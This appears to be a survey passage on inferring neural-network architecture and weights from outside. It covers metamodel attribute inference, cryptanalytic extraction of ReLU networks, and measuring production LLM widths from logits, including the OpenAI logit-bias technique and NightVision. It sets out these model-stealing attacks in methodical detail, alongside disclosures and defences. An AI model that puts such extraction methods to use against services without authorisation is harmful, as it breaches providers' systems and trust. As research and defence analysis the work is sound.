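E is average accuracy in the harder test, R is average accuracy when the researchers divided the models at random, and C is the accuracy from guessing. All three exclude the attributes used to separate the models. A score of 100% means the mismatch did not reduce accuracy, and 0% means the metamodel was no better than chance.

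In the hardest test, kennen-io trained on classifiers that used SGD or Adam with batches of 64 or 128, and then had to analyse classifiers that used RMSprop with batches of 256. Without optimiser and batch size, ten attributes remain. From the full results for the random division, R is 82.8% and C is 35.2%. Oh and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of 70.0%, which implies that E was about 68.5%:

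(68.5 − 35.2) ÷ (82.8 − 35.2) = 33.3 ÷ 47.6 = 70.0%

| Reference models | Black boxes | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 or 3 convolutional and 2 or 3 fully connected layers | 4 of each | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| SGD or Adam | RMSprop | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| SGD or Adam, batches of 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batches of 256 | 64.2% | 70.0% |
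| Two quarters of the data | The other two quarters | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| A quarter of the data | Half or all of the data | 81.7% | 86.8% |

Oh and colleagues take this to mean that failing to cover a few attributes is "not too damaging". That seems fair for the other attributes, but the scores leave out the ones the reference models failed to cover, which the metamodel cannot identify correctly. If it was trained only on classifiers that used SGD or Adam, it will classify an RMSprop classifier as using one of those two, possibly with high confidence. The test classifiers also followed the same basic plan as the reference models and recognised the same kind of digits.

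### From digits to photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and classifiers for it are much slower to train. Oh and colleagues therefore used 19 ready-made ones that came with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. These came from five architectural families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation (extra layers that rescale the numbers passing through), ResNet and DenseNet. In each trial, they held out one network from each family for testing and trained kennen-o on the other fourteen. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

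The families aren't trivial to tell apart. The ResNets alone range from 21 to 156 layers, and adding batch normalisation to a VGG network hardly changes its parameter count. But 19 networks is a small sample, and they all came from one library. The experiment doesn't show whether kennen-o would recognise a ResNet that another developer had trained differently.

Oh and colleagues then used the predicted family to choose which networks to develop faint, misleading disturbances on. They measured how often the targets mislabelled 100 validation photographs:

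| What the attacker knows | Photographs mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Neither network nor family, so the attack uses several families | 82.2% |
| The family predicted by kennen-o | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact network | 100% |

Knowing the target's family raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points overall, and the metamodel provided most of that gain. The gain varied a lot by family. For ResNet targets, attacks developed on other ResNets succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 75% for attacks developed on a mixture of families. For SqueezeNet targets, the mixture did better, at 70% compared with 64%, probably because there was only one other SqueezeNet to develop the attack on.

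### What the answers might be giving away

Oh and colleagues offer some clues to why the method works, though they say a full account is beyond the scope of their paper. They plotted the black-box classifiers on a two-dimensional map that placed those with similar answers close together. Classifiers with dropout formed visible clusters, as did those that used RMSprop or the tanh activation function. The clusters for max-pooling and grid size became clearer with kennen-io's designed images.

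The metamodels also confused classifiers with two and three convolutional layers more often than those with two and four. Oh and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the answers contain real information about depth rather than accidental quirks. But the same pattern would appear if the metamodels relied on something that merely tends to change with depth. If deeper classifiers in the collection were usually more confident, for example, a metamodel could estimate depth from confidence and would still mix up neighbouring depths most often. A developer who softened the probabilities before returning them might then make a deep network look shallow.

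Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because softening the probabilities leaves the order of the digits unchanged, and kennen-o was nearly as accurate when given only that order. It is also unclear why kennen-io performs better than kennen-o on unfamiliar classifiers, since its strange images might be expected to make it more dependent on the particular classifiers used to design them. Oh and colleagues left this question for future work.

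### When the training data is unknown

In nearly all of these experiments, the reference models and the target were trained on the same collection of images, but an outsider rarely knows what a commercial model was trained on. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) show how much kennen depends on shared training data. They trained the reference models on cartoons and tested the metamodel on black boxes with the same architecture. Its accuracy averaged about 80% when the black box was also trained on cartoons, but only about 40%, close to chance, when it was trained on photographs or sketches.

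DREAM uses reference models from several domains, meaning sets of images that show the same categories in different styles. It then tries to remove whatever in their answers depends on the domain. A network called the generator, G, compresses each model's answers O to 128 numbers. For each domain i, another network called a discriminator, Dᵢ, looks at those numbers and estimates the probability that the model came from that domain. The two are trained against each other on

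V(Dᵢ, G) = E_own[ log Dᵢ(G(O)) ] + Σ E_other[ log(1 − Dᵢ(G(O))) ]

E_own averages over models from domain i, and the sum adds the corresponding average for each of the other domains. V is high when the discriminator correctly identifies which domain the models came from. Training adjusts the discriminators to raise V and the generator to lower it, until the 128 numbers contain little information about the domain. At the same time, a metamodel learns to predict attributes from those numbers, and λ sets the weight given to its errors. Without the metamodel, the generator could succeed by discarding all information, including the evidence about attributes.

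Li and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers in each of seven domains: three styles of picture and four collections of handwritten digits. In each test, DREAM learned from the other domains in the same group and then predicted nine attributes from 100 queries. Guessing would score 39.8%. The kennen column is a version of kennen-o trained on the same mixture of domains:

| Target's training images | kennen | DREAM |
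|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.5% | 52.4% |
| Cartoons | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Sketches | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| MNIST digits | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| EMNIST digits | 50.1% | 56.9% |
| DIDA digits | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| USPS digits | 44.2% | 48.0% |

DREAM was better every time, by about three to eight points, but it still fell far short of what kennen can infer when the training data is known. For cartoons, DREAM scored about 9 points above chance, whereas kennen scored about 40 points above chance when its reference models had also been trained on cartoons. This comparison is rough because the kennen figure comes from a small demonstration.

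Some of DREAM's success may also simply reflect differences in how accurate the classifiers were. It did especially well at predicting whether a classifier had batch normalisation, with 72.5% for sketches and 91.0% for EMNIST digits. Unlike Oh and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not discard weak classifiers. Among the photograph classifiers, those with and without batch normalisation differed in average accuracy by about nine percentage points. With a gap like that, a metamodel could predict batch normalisation just from how often a classifier is right.

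DREAM sometimes did worse than simpler methods on individual attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that pulling the domains too close together can remove useful evidence, and that the best value of λ differs between attributes. An outsider still needs images of roughly the right categories, though the match can be fairly loose. When the reference models had learned only five of the target's seven categories, the average for sketches fell only from 51.5% to 50.0%.

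The results were still good enough to help someone copy a model. Li and colleagues used an existing method to copy a black-box model, and the copy reached 62.8% accuracy with the architecture DREAM had inferred. This was better than the result with a random architecture and close to the result with the true one.

### Other evidence and other labels

A metamodel can also work from evidence other than a classifier's answers. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) describes a network that examines images altered to fool a classifier and predicts attributes of the classifier the attacker used to make them, such as its architecture type, activation function and kernel size. An investigator who finds such images could use these predictions to work out what tools the attacker had.

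Generative models produce text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so their answers must be turned into numbers before a classifier can read them. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar answers. Its metamodels predict whether a model's training data included sensitive information and how safe the model is. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) continues this work.

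These methods still tend to depend on a predefined list of possible answers. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) defines an architecture inference attack as choosing from a fixed set of architectures, using side information such as a graph of the training loss or the computer's power consumption. If the true architecture isn't in the set, the attack will choose a wrong one unless it can decline to answer. The method in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024), which can decline, identified the pre-trained network inside 16 of 18 image-classification services and didn't name a wrong one for the other two.

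*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both recover the architecture of small networks without any reference models, using the target's answers to carefully chosen queries.

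## Recovering a small network's weights and architecture exactly

An outsider who finds the corners in a ReLU network's output can work out the units that cause them. ReLU is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, so a network that only takes weighted sums and applies ReLU has an output made of straight pieces. The output can bend only at inputs where the sum inside some unit passes through zero.

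### One input and two units

Take the network

f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1)

Below x = 0 both units output zero, so the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and the slope is 1. Above 1 both are active, and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. Someone who doesn't know the formula can measure these slopes by querying pairs of nearby points. The two bends indicate two units, their positions give the thresholds (0 and 1), and the changes in slope give the weights (1 and −2). Two units with the same threshold would look like one.

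The slope is 1 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 2, so there must be a bend in between. The outsider could find it by repeatedly halving the interval, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses a shortcut. The two straight pieces lie on the lines y = x and y = 2 − x, which cross at (1, 1). One more query confirms that f(1) = 1, so the threshold is 1. But the shortcut can go wrong. Starting from x = −1 and x = 3, the lines are y = 0 and y = 2 − x, which cross at x = 2. Since f(2) = 0, the check passes even though there is no bend there. Carlini and colleagues say that such errors don't occur in practice, and measuring the slope on both sides of x = 2 would expose this one.

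A bend doesn't show on which side its unit is active. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) bend at 0, where the slope rises by 1. The two units in the example allow four combinations, which would give slopes of 0, −1, 2 and 1 to the left of both bends. The measured slope there is 0, so only the original formula fits (assuming the input has no direct connection to the output). A layer of d units has 2ᵈ combinations, so this step takes a great deal of computation in wide layers.

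### Many inputs and several layers

With several inputs, a unit computes relu(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b is a fixed number called the bias. The output bends wherever w·x + b = 0. These points form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. At a point x on this boundary, an outsider can take a small step of size ε in a direction Δ, take the opposite step as well, and calculate

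[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] ÷ ε = c · |w·Δ|

The other units are linear this close to x, so their contributions cancel. The constant c depends on the weights between this unit and the output. Suppose the result is 6 for a step along the first input and 8 for a step along the second. The sizes of the two weights are then in the ratio 3 to 4. Stepping along both inputs at once gives 14 if the weights have the same sign and 2 if they have opposite signs. Repeating this for every input gives w up to an overall multiple, and b follows because w·x + b is zero at x.

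A unit in the second layer receives the outputs of the first, so its boundary bends where a first-layer unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, apart from exceptional cases, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the units are in the same layer. The pattern of boundaries therefore gives the depth of the network and the width of each layer, and the amount of bending gives the weight between two units.

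Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches for bends along long random lines and fits a hyperplane to the boundary around each one. It then checks whether the boundary is still on that hyperplane far away, as it will be if the unit that produces the bend is in the first layer. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers. They tried to recover the second layer only in two-layer networks, where they sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

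### Peeling off one layer at a time

Carlini and colleagues treated the problem as code-breaking, in which an attacker who can choose messages and see their encrypted forms tries to work out the key. Here the weights are the key. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and move on to the second. The main complication is that about half the units in a layer output zero for any given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several points on the same boundary.

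An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can also grow to 10⁻⁴ in the second and prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the approximate weights to predict where a boundary lies, query nearby to find its true position, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

They measure success by how closely the numerical outputs of the original f and the copy g agree:

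probability that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε is at least 1 − δ

This is much stricter than fidelity, which only compares labels. The table gives bounds on ε for δ = 0, so the bounds hold for every input in the range considered. The first column lists the number of inputs, the width of each hidden layer and the number of outputs.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest possible output error |
|---|---|---|---|
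| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Extracting the largest of Carlini and colleagues' networks, which was trained on MNIST digits, took less than an hour. On the 10-10-10-1 network, Rolnick and Körding's method needed about 4 million queries and left a possible error of about 0.1. But unlike Carlini and colleagues' method, it doesn't require knowing the network's depth and widths in advance.

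Carlini and colleagues find the side on which a unit is active by looking for two inputs, one that pushes only that unit slightly up and another that pushes it slightly down. ReLU blocks one of the changes, so exactly one of the two inputs leaves the output unchanged. In networks with layers that widen, such inputs may not exist, and the attacker has to try every combination of active sides, about a million for 20 units and more than 10⁷⁷ for 256.

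### What the early claims had missed

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to avoid trying every combination. They make a small change to the input that moves one unit's sum as much as possible, and check whether the output responds strongly, as it should if the unit is active. They repeat this at many points and go with the majority result. The amount of work grows polynomially with the size of the network, instead of doubling with every extra unit. They reported that the method worked on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, about 1.2 million weights.

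Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this experiment covered only the signs. It assumed that the attacker had already recovered the sizes of the weights by the 2020 method, which didn't work beyond the third hidden layer. Foerster and colleagues had tried the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units. After 36 hours, they had recovered only six units in the fourth layer.

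Liu and colleagues found two causes. First, if only two units in an early layer are active near some input, everything after that layer can vary in only two independent ways, so the equations for a later unit with three unknown weights have no unique solution. In one network, only about 6% of the points found for the fourth layer gave solvable equations. By combining the possible solutions from different points, the researchers could use at least 90% of the points. Second, units from deeper layers could be mistaken for units in the layer under attack, which Carlini and colleagues had thought very unlikely.

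After addressing both problems, Liu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. The attack on the one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, took about 20 hours and over 900 million queries. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but 98% of that network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. A better measure is the share of inputs that don't depend on any missing weight, which was 73%. The attack also failed in the seventh layer of a network with hidden layers 16 units wide. Their claim to extract at least eight layers consistently therefore holds for the wider network only if the attacker has all the earlier layers correct before starting each new one.

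These attacks assumed a known architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes this assumption. Its attack guesses the width of a layer, starting from one unit, and tries to recover the weights under each guess. If the guess is too high, the surplus units receive weights of zero in the next layer. A separate test identifies the last hidden layer, so the attacker knows when to stop. The method found the correct architecture of every network tested, including a 784-64-64-10 digit classifier. The faster of its two versions needed about 8 million queries and 44 minutes for that classifier. In some of the other runs, the researchers supplied the correct signs themselves. None of the networks they report in detail had more than three hidden layers.

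### When only the label is visible

Most of this work needs the network's raw numerical output, but a classifier may return only a label. The label changes where the two highest scores are tied. For a relu network, the tied inputs form flat pieces that meet at bends, and the bends again mark where a unit switches on or off. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, claimed that an attacker can recover the weights from labels alone in polynomial time. The deepest layer they reached was the fourth layer of one network, and Liu and colleagues argue that this layer was so narrow that the usual problems did not arise.

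Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. They argue that its assumptions become less realistic in deeper layers, and that the number of queries needed to meet them grows exponentially with depth. More recent work has made parts of the attack faster. For example, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) groups the points by unit, recovers each unit's weights and bias up to a shared sign, and then determines the sign. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends label-only recovery to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

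### How far the function determines the weights

No method can distinguish networks that give the same answer to every input, like the absolute-value networks described earlier. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, never changes a relu network's output. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because relu(cz) = c · relu(z).

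For some networks, mathematicians have proved exactly which changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Charles Fefferman showed in 1994 that the output of a tanh network determines its depth, widths and weights, except for the order of the units and sign flips, provided that the weights avoid certain special values. Signs can be flipped because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For relu, Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that every architecture whose layers never widen includes networks for which only reordering and rescaling units preserve the output. Their result doesn't show this for every relu network. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) considers the harder question of when a finite number of queries is enough to identify a network.

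Rolnick and Körding's theorem covers almost all relu networks that meet two conditions. Each boundary must produce a real change in the output, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross somewhere. Here is a network that breaks the second condition:

relu(relu(x) + w · relu(−x) − 1)

If w is zero or negative, this equals relu(x − 1) for every x, because the unit that w multiplies is active only when the final unit is off. Changing w from −1 to −5 therefore doesn't change any answer.

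Current methods also can't recover some weights that affect the output, because those weights have no effect at the points where a bend occurs. Liu and colleagues found eight such weights in one of their digit classifiers, and doubling the number of points they used did not reduce that number.

### Both a copy and a description

Like mimicry, exact recovery produces a network that can label new inputs. It also counts as attribute extraction if it reveals attributes the attacker didn't already know, such as the number of layers and their widths. Carlini and colleagues had to supply the architecture, so their attack recovered weights but no new facts about depth or width. Methods that infer the architecture as well as the weights produce both a working network and new facts about its attributes.

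The description is more reliable than one based on a surrogate because the theorems connect the function to how the network is built, at least for networks that meet their conditions. But it leaves out anything that never affects the answers. An auditor using these methods would count two identical units as one and miss any unit that is always off, so the recovered parameter count could be lower than the declared one even if the declaration is correct. The weights also don't directly show which optimiser or training data produced them. They do let the auditor use methods that need access to a model's internals, which could help explain why the network mistook a 4 for a 9.

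*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) assembles partly recovered weights into a network and trains the rest to mimic the target, using the target's labels, while preserving what it has already recovered. Its experiments used privileged information to construct the starting weights, so they don't show that an outsider could do the same.

### Why large language models are out of reach

Even image classifiers rarely offer the conditions these attacks need. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit outputs and that attackers can submit any numbers as input. Liu and colleagues query values between −1,000 and 1,000, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it can't hold negative values or tiny steps. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that adding noise or returning only the label easily defeats their attack. The later label-only methods make returning only the label a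 weaker defence, but only for small networks.

Language models present further obstacles. Their inputs are discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change them by tiny amounts. They also contain smooth operations, so their outputs don't have the sharp bends that mark relu units. Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity the only essential assumption of their attack. Cryptographers have since extended such attacks to some other activation functions, but on small networks. The 784-128-1 network took about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would need 3 trillion queries, and the results for deep networks suggest that the true number would be far higher. However, a different method can partly recover a language model's last layer, because that layer only takes weighted sums.

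## Measuring the width of a language model from its output probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a list of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer. The length of this list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The last layer computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list. The vocabulary is far larger than the list, so an outsider who collects enough logits can work out the width.

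### Why the logits give the width away

Call the final list of numbers h, and suppose it has d entries. Call the last layer's table of weights W, with one row for each token. The logits are

z = Wh

Take a tiny model with d = 2 and four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of h by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the results. Three prompts might give:

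| Prompt | h | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 0) |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the answer to C is 0.8 times the answer to A plus 0.4 times the answer to B. The logits for the first two tokens are enough to find 0.8 and 0.4, and the same weights give the correct values for the other two logits, 4 and 0. The answer to any further prompt is also a combination of the answers to A and B, because every list of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The answers therefore span only two dimensions, even though each has four entries.

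The logits from any number of prompts span at most d dimensions. They span exactly d if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is a linear combination of the others. To measure d, the outsider needs logits for more than d tokens on each of more than d prompts, but not for the whole vocabulary.

Commercial services return the logarithms of probabilities instead of logits:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

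The subtracted term is the same for every token in an answer, so subtracting the answer's average from each value removes it. For prompt A, the logits and the log-probabilities both become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25). Subtracting the average can't add a dimension, so the limit of d still holds.

Real answers also contain rounding errors, which means they never line up perfectly. Singular values deal with this problem. They come from a calculation that finds perpendicular directions accounting for all the answers, and each singular value measures how far the answers extend in one direction. For the three prompts above, the singular values are about 7.9, 2.5 and 0. If rounding turned the first logit for C from 2 into 2.01, the last singular value would be about 0.006 instead of 0. The width is the position just before the steepest drop:

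estimated width = the i that makes σᵢ ÷ σᵢ₊₁ largest

Here 7.9 ÷ 2.5 is about 3 and 2.5 ÷ 0.006 is over 400, so the estimate is 2.

### The widths of OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tried it on six open models whose widths were public. The estimate was right or off by one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192.

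The exception was GPT-2 Small, which is 768 dimensions wide but gave an estimate of 757. About a dozen of its dimensions vary so little that rounding hides them, and they reappeared when the researchers ran the model with more precise arithmetic. The method therefore counts only the dimensions it can detect in a model's outputs, which can be fewer than the model has.

No commercial service returned log-probabilities for every token. OpenAI's interface returned them for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to any token's logit. A large enough bias moves an unlikely token into the top five, and the user, who knows the size of the bias, can then subtract it. Carlini and colleagues used this to reconstruct the full set of log-probabilities a few tokens at a time.

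| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The result is unusually reliable because OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiment, confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths.

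The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in total, but only up to a symmetry. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

In the tiny model, for example, someone could double the first column of W and halve the first entry of every h without changing any logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that because of this, nobody can determine a transformer's W exactly from its answers. To check their result, they chose the G that brought their matrix closest to the real one. The remaining error was below 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

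The last layer is a small part of most models. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. The method doesn't extend to the layer before it, because the operations in between are non-linear and the argument about dimensions no longer applies. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but they thought the result mattered because nobody had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer before.

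An outsider can also tell from the answers how a model rescales h before the last layer. One common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries, which removes one dimension. It then usually adds a fixed list of numbers, which brings the count back to d. If the outsider subtracts the average answer over all prompts, the fixed list cancels and the count falls to d − 1. The main alternative, RMSNorm, does not subtract the entries' average, so its count stays at d. Ada and Babbage both showed the drop, as expected, since GPT-3 took almost all of its architecture from GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

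### A published guess for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. They collected almost 6,000 complete answers in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096.

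They estimated the width at 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two, and because faulty answers can add dimensions but not remove them. If 504 of the answers were faulty, a model 4,096 wide would appear to be 4,600 wide. Faults are plausible, because OpenAI's service sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same query. The argument from powers of two is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't always use them. Its Babbage-002 is 1,536 wide and its GPT-2 XL is 1,600 wide. The measurement is better evidence that the width was no more than about 4,650 than that it was 4,096.

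Finlayson and colleagues also showed that the pattern in the logits can identify a model. In the tiny model above, every answer satisfies z₃ = z₁ + z₂ and z₄ = z₁ − z₂. Answers from a model with a different last layer would almost certainly satisfy different equations. Someone who knows the equations for several models can therefore tell which of them produced a complete answer, without knowing the prompt. They tested this on Pythia-70m, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training. An answer from one copy fitted that copy's equations, but not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

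Customers could use the same test to detect unannounced updates. If a model's answers change but still satisfy the old equations, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the equations change, the last layer has changed too. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might want to keep this kind of access because it lets customers check what they are paying for. Carlini and colleagues spent more of their paper on how to prevent it.

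### What providers changed

The researchers who found the attack warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted the use of log-probabilities and logit bias together. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had not offered logit bias.

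Developers noticed the change at OpenAI, and one wrote in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive, but an outsider can still find how much bias it takes to make the model pick an unlikely token, which gives the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack costs ten times as much without log-probabilities as with both log-probabilities and logit bias.

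Some providers may have restricted access much further since then. Ellis, Wang and colleagues write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now reveal the log-probability of only the chosen token and don't allow logit bias. OpenAI, however, still documents the logit-bias setting, and its newer interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026).

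Other services often reveal less than Ellis and colleagues assume. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers. Of the 710 model services that responded, only 164 (23%) returned any log-probabilities. Those that did usually returned 20 per token, though some returned five or eight.

Twenty log-probabilities from one answer can reveal the numerical precision of a model's logits. Each log-probability is a logit minus the same unknown number. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried different values for that number until all the resulting logits could be stored in a particular number format. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise 16-bit format.

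A provider could also interfere with measuring the width itself. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise, too weak to affect the model's predictions much. An auditor who relied on the singular values would then have measured the model's width as 1,024 instead of 768.

### Working from one probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, needs only the token the model outputs and its log-probability. In a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, an answer that gave every token's log-probability would fill a whole row, but each NightVision query fills only one cell. The argument about dimensions still works on part of the table, as long as that part has no gaps and has more than d rows and more than d columns.

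To fill enough cells, NightVision sends each prompt to the model many times and gets a randomly sampled next token each time. If one prompt produces tokens 1, 3, 4 and 7, and another produces 1, 4, 5 and 7, both rows have entries for tokens 1, 4 and 7, which form the common set. With thousands of prompts, few tokens appear in every row, so NightVision repeatedly discards the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain.

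Ordinary prompts would make this far too slow, because the model would keep producing the same few tokens. The researchers used short strings of unusual characters, which spread the probability over far more tokens. They also raised the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. For one of their good prompts, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one. For a poor prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%.

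The width is harder to read from the resulting table because the singular values fade into the rounding noise, whereas with complete answers they drop sharply at d. NightVision takes the point where the curve bends most, within an expected range of widths, and rounds up to a multiple of 128.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. Guessing 2,048 every time would be exactly right for eleven models, but off by about 41% on average. NightVision's estimates therefore contain real information about width, but a 23% error is large in practice. It could make a model 4,096 wide look about 3,150 wide, which is close to the width of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model than most with a width of 4,096.

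Part of the problem is that even 20 billion queries may be too few. NightVision used that many, the most in the study, on Llama 3.1 8B by sending 20,000 prompts a million times each. It searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, so it couldn't have found the model's true width of 4,096. The average error was lower, at 9%, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

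Ellis and colleagues say that measuring the width of a model with billions of parameters takes more than 200 billion tokens, counting both prompts and answers. Typical budgets were around 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 per model at $1 per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an attack that could also use logit bias. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, so they didn't face usage limits or the risk that a provider would notice billions of queries made of strange characters.

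### Depth from response times

NightVision also estimates a model's depth, from how long the model takes to respond. It sends long prompts and asks for a single token in return, so that most of the time goes on processing the prompt. Every layer of a standard transformer compares each token in the prompt with the others. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, the work in each layer therefore grows roughly with ℓ², and the response time is about

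T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

L is the number of layers, α covers fixed delays, and β depends on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues estimated α and β from reference models of known depth and width. They could then time a new model, put in its estimated width d and solve for L. Since the formula depends on L multiplied by d, a width estimate 20% too low makes the depth estimate 25% too high.

To get the parameter count P, they assumed that the model is built like Llama and has a vocabulary of V tokens. With their default settings, and leaving out a negligible term, the formula is

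P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For Llama 3.1 8B, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion parameters. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, it gives only about 3.2 billion, even with the correct width of 2,048 and depth of 48 layers. Where possible, the researchers replaced the default settings with values from a registry of known architectures, but an outsider couldn't do that for a secret model.

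For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were wrong by about 53% on average when the researchers supplied an accurate width. When they used NightVision's own width estimates, with a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors were roughly 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Oddly, the depth estimates were better with the less accurate widths, possibly because the averages cover different models. A 65% error could put the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model anywhere from 2.8 to 13.2 billion. For models below three billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were often above 100%.

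Response time isn't part of a model's input-output behaviour. The same network responds sooner on a faster chip, though its answers are the same apart from small rounding differences. A provider can also change the response time by delaying every reply, splitting the work among several chips or reusing earlier calculations. Ellis and colleagues allow for differences in hardware by comparing several models on the same service, and this worked about equally well when they moved between two types of Nvidia chip. But they haven't tested it in varied serving conditions, and a busy commercial service is likely to be much less predictable than their own machines.

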